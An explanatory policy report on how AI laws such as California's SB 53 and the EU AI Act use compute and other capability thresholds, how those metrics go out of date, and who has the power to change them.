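# Who should be allowed to change the capability metrics written into AI rules

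## What a capability metric is and what it means to change one

Laws and company policies on advanced AI generally place extra duties only on the developers of the most capable models. To identify those models, the drafters of a rule usually choose a capability metric, a measurable quantity that stands for how capable a model is, and set a threshold, the value at which the duties begin. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and requires anyone who releases such a model to publish a report on it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act uses the same metric with a lower threshold, 10^25.

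*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a precise definition because a developer who cannot tell whether a rule applies may waste money complying out of caution or break the law unintentionally. Precision also has drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws the line at a single point, and that drafters have to work with measurable quantities even where nobody can fully measure the risk.

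AI also changes so fast that a well-chosen threshold may become a poor one within a few years, so somebody needs the power to change it. Whoever holds that power can also use it to weaken the rule. How much harm they can do depends on which parts of the metric they can change, and a metric includes more than the number written in the law.

### Kinds of metric

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, as the model works through a large body of text in small pieces called tokens. For many language models the total comes to about six operations per parameter per token:

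C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. In a worked case from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer can also count from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, by the arithmetic of Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, so 10^26 is more than half a million chip-weeks. Their case for compute is largely practical: a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing how the model works.

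Benchmark scores come closer to what people usually mean by capability. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a widely used one, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. But a model has to exist before it can be scored, so a duty about how it is trained cannot depend on its score.

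Other rules describe a dangerous capability in words. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, referred among other things to models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical and biological weapons. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish rely on similar descriptions. To test whether a model fits such a description, evaluators can have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, outlines this method. The results are the most direct evidence of danger available, but they are slow to collect, and somebody still has to judge how much help is "substantial".

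Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into a usable product. At each token the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the average, over N tokens, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it).

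Perplexity is the exponential of this number, so the two carry the same information. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a metric for developers to share in setting safety standards, a proposal already in dispute. Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists further figures from Pachocki's post: about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the step from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%. Differences in the second decimal place therefore matter a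 good deal, and a different test text would give different numbers for the same models.

Drafters add revenue and spending thresholds to spare small firms, though neither measures capability. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of generic measures of company size because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a headcount or revenue test may cover a large firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

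### From compute to risk

The rules are meant to limit risk, and each of these quantities is only an indirect measure of it. Heim and Koessler link compute to risk in three steps. More training compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk but still prefer it to the alternatives as a first filter.

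The relationship between compute and loss holds for a given training method, and methods improve. In September 2026, the AI company Magic announced that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the operations (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). A compute threshold set between the two would cover DeepSeek's model but not Magic's equivalent.

Capability does not always improve evenly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement. They may be right, but the jumps still matter to regulators, who often care specifically about whether the model gets the answer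 right.

Besides the model itself, risk depends on how many people want to misuse it, how able they are, and how well society can absorb an attack or a failure. A count of operations does not measure how a developer distributes a model or who comes to depend on it.

A metric further along the chain relies on fewer weak links. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who makes this point in favour of loss. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research, the employee argues, seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a count of operations misses. But the better proxy is usually harder to measure, or harder for an outsider to check. OpenAI's figures are hard to check, for example, because the test text is private. Heim and Koessler conclude that crude, easily measured proxies should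 trigger light and provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that the test results should decide the heavier ones.

Metrics that measure the real concern only indirectly also invite gaming. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* applies it to compute thresholds in particular, as proxies for a proxy. Some metrics are easier to game than others. A developer may be able to lower a model's benchmark score on purpose while keeping the model as useful as before, but training it with less compute, by the same method, generally makes it worse. Heim and Koessler count this among the strengths of compute as a metric. That strength applies to the compute a developer actually uses, but the compute it reports depends on what the rule requires it to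 include.

### The four parts of a metric

Heim and Koessler divide making such a rule into five decisions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what threshold to set, and what the models' developers must then do. An existing rule has four parts that someone could change: the quantity measured, the method of counting it, the threshold, and the duty that follows. The choice of metric covers the first two, which can change separately.

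SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, illustrates a change in the quantity measured. The version that passed the state senate in May covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or enough compute that one could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. The final version kept the 10^26 figure but replaced the performance test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the early wording guarded against missing efficient models in the future, while the later wording guarded against catching cheap ones. The cost test made no difference at the time, because training on that scale cost more than $100 million anyway, but it would have had an effect later as compute became cheaper.

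A change to the number is the easiest to see. In 2025 the European Commission set a threshold for what counts as a "general-purpose" model, a lower category than the one that begins at 10^25 FLOP. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Orrick, shows that the Commission's consultation paper set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP and its final guidelines raised it to 10^23.

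A legislature can change the duty without moving the threshold. Under SB 53, every developer that releases a frontier model must publish a transparency report, but only those above the revenue line must also write and follow a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state. A legislature could remove those extra duties from the largest companies without changing the definition of a frontier model. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold, so a legislature that makes the duties heavier can expect requests to raise the number or narrow what counts toward it.

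There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and the main texts differ on what to count. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. They then improve it by fine-tuning it on smaller sets of examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They may also use synthetic data, which is text that a model generated for the purpose. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data.

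The European Commission goes into more detail. It says developers of the largest models should count the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out the compute used for publicly accessible synthetic data, experiments that only taught the staff something, the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the larger "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output. Most of these choices have reasons behind them. For instance, public synthetic text may be impossible to tell from other public text. But each choice moves some models across a threshold.

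### A worked count

Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a developer used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the rule covers the model. If the body in charge of the counting rules then decides that only pretraining counts, the total falls to 0.9 × 10^26 and the rule no longer covers the model, even though neither the model nor the threshold in the law has changed.

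Less drastic exclusions can have the same effect, depending on how the 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP is split between the two activities. The figures below are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| What counts | Reinforcement learning 0.2, synthetic data 0.1 | Reinforcement learning 0.05, synthetic data 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.20, covered | 1.20, covered |
| Synthetic data only for the one sample in ten that the developer kept | 1.11, covered | 0.975, free |
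| Reinforcement learning but no synthetic data | 1.10, covered | 0.95, free |
| Pretraining only | 0.90, free | 0.90, free |

In the right-hand column, whether the law applies depends on a rule about discarded samples, which few legislators would recognise as a decision about scope. The tolerance for error can matter as much. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. With that margin, a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^26 could count every activity, report 0.93 × 10^26 in good faith and stay below the threshold.

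The developer does the initial counting, which adds another difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that a policy can fail when regulated companies alone decide whether it applies to them, because most may conclude that it does not.

The counting rules can also be much easier to change than the number. The 10^25 threshold is part of the AI Act, and the Commission can amend it only by a delegated act, to which the European Parliament or the Council may object. The counting rules are in guidelines, which the Commission can amend or withdraw itself. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission says the list of exclusions "may change as technology evolves". California put both the number and the counting rule in the statute, which gives them the same protection but leaves the status of synthetic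 data to interpretation.

### Stale metrics and convenient redefinitions

A metric can become stale over time, meaning that it no longer picks out the models the rule was meant to cover. The opposite danger is a convenient redefinition, in which someone changes the metric because the old one had become burdensome or awkward for them. This may be a company close to a threshold it set for itself, a government trying to attract investment, or an agency short of staff.

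An outdated metric can be too strict or too loose. Better training methods put powerful models below a fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring smaller firms above the same threshold, and experience may show that many of the models it covers are harmless, which are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler accept both arguments and say that the right direction is not obvious. The group of models that a rule is meant to cover may also change. The AI Act's upper category consists of models that match or exceed "the most advanced", and the European Commission does not read this as a fixed level of capability. A fixed number will therefore stop matching the category over time, even if it was exactly right at first.

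A proposal to relax a metric is therefore not suspicious in itself, but an honest correction and a self-serving one can have the same wording. In 2024, before much money depended on the question, Heim and Koessler recommended the exclusion used in the worked example, which counts only pretraining compute. They argued that research had tied performance to pretraining compute specifically, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers and their customers fine-tune models so often that measuring each version again would be impractical. The point about size is weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an increasing focus on reinforcement learning among the leading laboratories, and in the example the later stages use a third as much compute as pretraining. The practical point still has some force. A company that wanted its model out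 of scope could therefore propose the exclusion today, cite a serious paper for it, and be partly right.

The Commission's move from 10^22 to 10^23 raises the same question in a milder form. The Commission said that the models below 10^23 among its original examples came from academic groups and non-profit bodies, which it did not think representative of what the Act should cover. The change also helped any commercial developer with a model between the two thresholds. One of the eight widely used models in the final annex, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the new threshold. There is little reason to doubt the Commission's explanation. It consulted the public for a month and printed its reason next to the number, so outsiders can at least test the argument against the examples. Motives are harder to test, but outsiders can establish who proposed a change, who gained from it, and whether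 anyone with different interests could have refused it.

On that last point the available procedures differ widely.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula that updates itself | Nobody, once the rule is in force | The drafters, in advance | Whoever can amend the rule |
| Act of a legislature | Legislators, sometimes on an agency's advice | The legislature | Either chamber; a governor or president by veto |
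| Notice period or legislative veto | The executive | The executive, unless the legislature objects in time | The legislature or part of it |
| EU delegated act | European Commission | European Commission | European Parliament or Council |
| American agency rulemaking | The agency | The agency, after public comment | White House reviewers; the courts |
| Standards body or benchmark maintainer | Members or maintainers | The committee or the maintainers | Other members; lawmakers, if the law names a fixed edition |
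| Revision of a company's own framework | Company staff | Company leadership | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Agreement among AI companies | Any participant | The participants jointly | Any company that declines to take part |

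## How fixed metrics go out of date, and formulas that update them

A fixed threshold can become too loose and too strict at the same time. It can miss capable models that were trained efficiently and, as training budgets grow, cover models with unremarkable capabilities. Raising or lowering the threshold cannot correct both errors.

Drafters can instead write a formula into the rule that updates the threshold without anyone having to decide each change. How well this works depends on how fast the old metric goes out of date and whether anyone can measure that.

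### The same capability from less compute

Researchers express gains in training efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If that factor is g, a capability that once took C FLOP to train takes C / g^t after t years. If g is 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. A developer could then match the first models that SB 53 covered with little more compute than the AI Act's threshold, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

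Threefold a year is a common estimate but not a settled one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, taken from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three from the falling price of a given benchmark score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start.

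| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 |

The rate in the bottom row could hardly last three years, but the other rates still differ enough to cause problems for anyone drafting a rule. They differ mainly because the data are poor. Companies often keep training compute secret, benchmarks saturate before they can record a long trend, and some published rates come from trend lines fitted to three or four models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) obtained yearly gains from 2× to 400× with this method, and calls it quite unreliable.

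The estimates also measure different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the yearly gain at only about 2.1× and attributes 88% of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that produce larger gains in larger training runs. If that is right, small developers gain less than the average suggests and will take longer to reach a given capability while staying below a compute threshold. But the paper extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at about 10^18.

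Other researchers track the least compute needed to reach each level of capability, and they find much higher rates of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a median of 16× per year and a weighted average of about 60×. This measure is arguably more relevant to a legal threshold, since a regulator wants to know how soon somebody can reach a regulated capability with an unregulated amount of compute. In an extreme case, Magic matched DeepSeek's model with about half the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020.

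Catching up may not take much invention either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of the public model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets, which a developer can download, accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Patel and Han warn, however, that data quality may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

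### Larger budgets

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Figures from late 2026 show that the supply behind that growth is also increasing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

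If a developer's largest model is at a tenth of the threshold and its training runs grow fourfold a year, it will reach the threshold in about 20 months, or 25 months if they grow threefold. American export limits on supercomputers similarly became obsolete as ordinary machines overtook them. When Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 in 2023, no known model had reached it. The first model in Epoch AI's database to reach it is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

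### Gains that the count misses

A third kind of decay affects the metric itself. In a joint October 2025 article with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when European legislators were drafting the AI Act. Compute for reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length, had since grown tenfold every three to five months. That is a rate of at least 250-fold a year, compared with four- to fivefold for pretraining. No company could sustain that pace for long, but it was enough to turn a minor stage of training into a major one.

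Counting the later stages, as SB 53 does, solves only part of the problem, because an operation used for reasoning training can add far more capability than one used for pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning on its model R1-Zero as it had used for pretraining, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. A rule that adds up all the compute would have shown an increase of about 20%. Pretraining loss would not have changed at all, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models that have roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

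Distillation lowers the compute count further. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) calls this the distillation loophole and proposes closing it by counting the teacher's training too. The paper points out that the often-quoted $6 million budget of DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of the stronger model it partly learned from.

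Some of the gain now comes after training. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and developers can connect it to a web browser or a coding environment. A count of training operations doesn't include this work. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure how much work the chips can do, and how much the extra work improves capability varies from task to task.

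The AI Act refers to the computation used for a model's "training", and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubted that regulators could stretch that word to cover the new sources of capability. Epoch AI concluded that officials could have updated the threshold from time to time if pretraining had merely become more efficient, but that a new threshold does little when the gains come from something the metric does not measure.

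A legislature that had followed this advice in 2025 and shifted its attention away from pretraining would have seen evidence within months that pretraining progress was speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then, from February 2026, by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reads the same data as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and a large improvement afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's test text is small. Whether or not the acceleration is real, a drafter in 2025 could not have known which stage of training would matter most by the end of 2026.

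### Benchmarks that run out

A threshold set as a test score avoids these difficulties, since a score reflects capability however a developer produced it. But a test stops distinguishing between models once they score near its maximum. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score on that FrontierMath tier was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. A law that adopted the tier at launch would have had a useful measure for about fourteen months.

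Once the leading models reach a benchmark's maximum score, weaker models catch up and the score no longer distinguishes between them. Raising the threshold, as one could with compute, doesn't fix this because scores can't exceed 100%. The maintainers can revise the benchmark or replace it with a harder one, but 80% on the new version is a different threshold from the 80% in the law.

### How many models a fixed line would cover

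Fixed metrics can also go out of date by covering too much, which is easier to forecast than covering too little. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the number of models above several compute thresholds to the end of 2028.

They began with the total compute available for AI. They had two estimates of its yearly growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold. They assigned 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models for release. Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Because the size of the largest model was uncertain, they drew its share of the total at random, mostly between 5% and 50%. Finally, they filled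 each size range with models until the compute ran out, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times.

The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last column counts only those released during that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
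| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table exaggerates the contrast between a fixed and a relative threshold, because the count above the fixed threshold is a running total and can only rise. The contrast remains when both are counted by year. Subtracting each median from the next gives roughly 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models a year above 10^25, while the number near the frontier stays at about 15.

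Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted intervals. The test is limited because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, and some intervals were wide, such as 36 to 128 for AI models above 10^23 in 2023. The medians are probably too low because the source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, leaves out obscure ones. The medians also exceed the number of models that any one law would cover, because some models are never available where that law applies.

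The forecast is difficult to check directly against late 2026. When it appeared in April 2025, Epoch AI knew of about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The nearest comparison for the end of 2026 is a projection by Epoch AI, which puts the number above 10^26 at around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Thirty is somewhat above Kumar and Manning's median of 24 and well inside their range. But both projections extrapolate from Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many such models there really are.

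Even if the count of 80 models is accurate, it would not prove that a threshold is out of date. If all 80 can do what worried the legislature, the rule is working and the regulator needs more staff. Kumar and Manning therefore say governments can either lighten the duties and add capacity to enforce them, or narrow the rule's scope.

### Scheduled steps

The simplest formula is a timetable. The law either lists the thresholds for future years or lowers the threshold by a set factor every January. The timetable needs no data once it is in force, and nobody can lobby an official to skip a scheduled change. Developers know years ahead what the threshold will be.

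A timetable set in advance relies entirely on a forecast by the drafters and their advisers. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 and cuts it threefold each year to keep up with efficiency. After three years it is 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency actually improved twofold a year, the threshold is 3.4 times too low to match the original capability. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it is 37 times too high. Even a poor timetable like this holds capability closer to constant than a threshold left at 10^26, which would be too high by a factor of 8 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

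A threshold that falls on a schedule covers many more models as training budgets grow. A legislature worried mainly about the regulator's workload would want scheduled increases instead. The drafters must therefore decide in advance which way of going out of date worries them more, and an acceleration like the one in OpenAI's loss figures can make their forecast wrong within a year. Casper and colleagues would have officials review thresholds and counting rules every three or six months, so updates would no longer be automatic but would reflect current information.

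According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the final text of SB 1047 kept the 10^26 figure only until January 1, 2027, when a state agency was to set its own. If the agency missed the date, the old figure would stay in force until it acted. This default prevented a gap in coverage, but it also let an agency that preferred the old figure keep it by doing nothing.

### Equivalence clauses

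An equivalence clause sets a fixed level of capability, regardless of how much compute is needed to reach it. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 included one alongside its threshold of 10^26 operations. The clause applied to models that could "reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with that much compute in 2024, and it referred to "benchmarks commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models.

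The sponsors meant this clause to account for algorithmic progress, and in principle it would have. With efficiency improving threefold a year, the clause would have reached models of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the law would then have covered close to the 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, instead of the 24 above 10^26. The clause could only widen the law, because a model that met either test was covered. Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the test was removed in the State Assembly.

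To apply the clause, a developer needed to know how a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would perform. Epoch AI's database contains no such model released that year, so a developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models. Later comparisons would have become harder, since models were approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks commonly used in 2024 and somebody would have had to test old models on new benchmarks.

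The developer would also have estimated what a quantity of compute could be expected to produce. This made some sense, because a developer could apply such a test before training began, which is impossible with a benchmark score. But the text did not settle whether a company with an unusually efficient method should judge by its own results or by what others would get from the same compute. A company that wanted to stay outside the law had reason to judge by what others would get and to make a low forecast. The AI Act also treats equivalent capability as a ground for coverage, but the Commission must decide to include a model on that ground, so the update is not automatic.

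### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold moves with the leading models. Kumar and Manning describe one in which, every three months, the regulator would record the largest training run to date, and the duties would then apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Epoch AI already uses a similar rule in its database, labelling a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released.

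This design is attractive because it covers a steady number of models each year, as the last column of the forecast shows. That lets a regulator with enough staff for fifteen models a year plan its work. The design also suits a law aimed at whichever models are "the most advanced" at the time, but it suits a law about dangerous capabilities much less well, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and a model trained with 10^26 is covered. A year later, the largest run has grown fivefold and the threshold is 2.5 × 10^26. An equally capable new model trained with 10^26 FLOP is no longer covered. With a threefold gain in efficiency, its developer needs only 3.3 × 10^25. The compute needed for the same capabilities has therefore fallen from twice the threshold to about an eighth of it, a fifteenfold drop in one year.

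An older capability does not become safe because the leading models have improved. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, produced working attacks on a widely used web browser for about $1,000 each. The best argument for letting the threshold rise is that defenders with stronger models may repair such weaknesses faster than before. That argument holds only where defenders have those models and use them in time, which a count of operations does not measure. Kumar and Manning leave open whether the threshold should rise, saying the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its distance to the frontier.

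A relative threshold also requires someone to keep measuring the frontier. The leading developers hold the figures, and many do not publish them. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) was still urging them in December 2026 to disclose the compute behind each model. Epoch AI has looked for undisclosed large models partly by checking which ones score as well as models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This method becomes less reliable as efficiency improves, because a high score no longer implies a large training run.

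A law could compel the leading developers to report their compute, but everyone else's threshold would then depend on those reports. If the largest developer overestimates its compute by 30%, every competitor's threshold rises by 30%. One exceptionally large training run can release a whole group of rivals from their duties, even if it didn't produce a better model. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so the largest run need not produce the most capable model. The drafters must also say whether unreleased models count. Excluding them makes the threshold lag behind the real frontier, but including them means that who is regulated can depend on a run no outsider has seen.

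A fixed floor would prevent the worst of these releases by keeping any model above a stated level covered, however far ahead the leaders move. But the floor is itself a fixed threshold, so it also goes out of date, and somebody still needs the power to amend it.

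## Leaving changes to the legislature

A threshold written into a statute normally stays the same until lawmakers pass another statute. In most American legislatures, that takes a majority in two chambers and the signature of a governor or president, or enough votes to override a veto. Several AI laws and bills leave changes to this process but add provisions such as yearly advice from an agency, proposals that wait for approval, or an expiration date for the law. Legislatures take no action on most bills, and these provisions determine what happens when lawmakers don't act.

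### Agencies that can only advise

SB 53 leaves it to the California legislature to change the law's numbers, but requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year. The department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, fifteen months after Governor Newsom signed the law, so the first review cycle is not yet complete.

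Under the statute, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These criteria favor training compute over benchmark scores and weigh heavily against pretraining loss on a company's private text. The department must also align its advice with any definition in federal law, as far as that suits the California act's purposes.

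The review's stated aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development. This is a relative standard, so a department that followed it literally would tend to recommend a higher number as the leading models advance. The legislature could ignore that advice. It acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and that further legislation may then be necessary.

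Even a prompt legislature would be slow compared with the technology. A bill responding to the first report would go through the 2027 session and, like most California laws, take effect the following January, about two and a quarter years after Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about twelvefold by then. California lawmakers can make an urgent bill effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. New York chose a quicker route by giving a state office the power to make rules.

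In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a federal version of the advisory design in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft uses the same 10^26 threshold and gives the advisory role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which would make yearly recommendations from 2028. The center would be well placed to give this advice because its other duties would include cataloging the metrics that industry and academics use, testing how well those metrics work, and tracking AI progress in the United States and among its competitors. It would also meet twice a year with government agencies and private companies, so the companies whose models the definitions cover would have regular access to the people advising on them.

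An agency that only advises cannot weaken the rule by itself. Its reports put some pressure on lawmakers, who would have to explain why they kept a number their own experts had called outdated. But the pressure is weak, because neither California's legislature nor Congress would have to vote on the advice.

### Approval before effect

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would give an agency a larger role. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing program in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical values that training produces). They could not release a system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

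The bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition of the systems it covers. The replacement could change the quantity measured as well as the number. It would take effect only after these steps:

1. The Secretary decides to propose a definition and issues it as a rule.
2. The Secretary submits the rule to Congress.
3. A member introduces a joint resolution approving it, and both chambers pass the resolution.
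4. The President signs the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

The old definition stays in force if anyone in this sequence fails to act. The Secretary "may" propose a definition but is not required to. The bill sets no deadline for Congress to vote and provides no way around committees that decline to take up a resolution. Under its usual rules, the Senate also needs 60 votes to end debate on a contested measure. S. 2938 has no faster procedure like the one Congress created in the Trade Act of 1974, which gave certain trade agreements a vote within a fixed time and without amendments.

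The Secretary's proposal gives Congress a finished text, prepared by a department with test results to draw on, which helps a legislature short of technical staff because lawmakers can accept it without writing a definition themselves. It gives Congress no new power, since a joint resolution passes in the same way as an ordinary bill. S. 2938 also requires the Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and to update it every year, and the plan must propose ways to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. The Secretary could therefore tell Congress every year that the threshold was out of date without ever proposing a new one.

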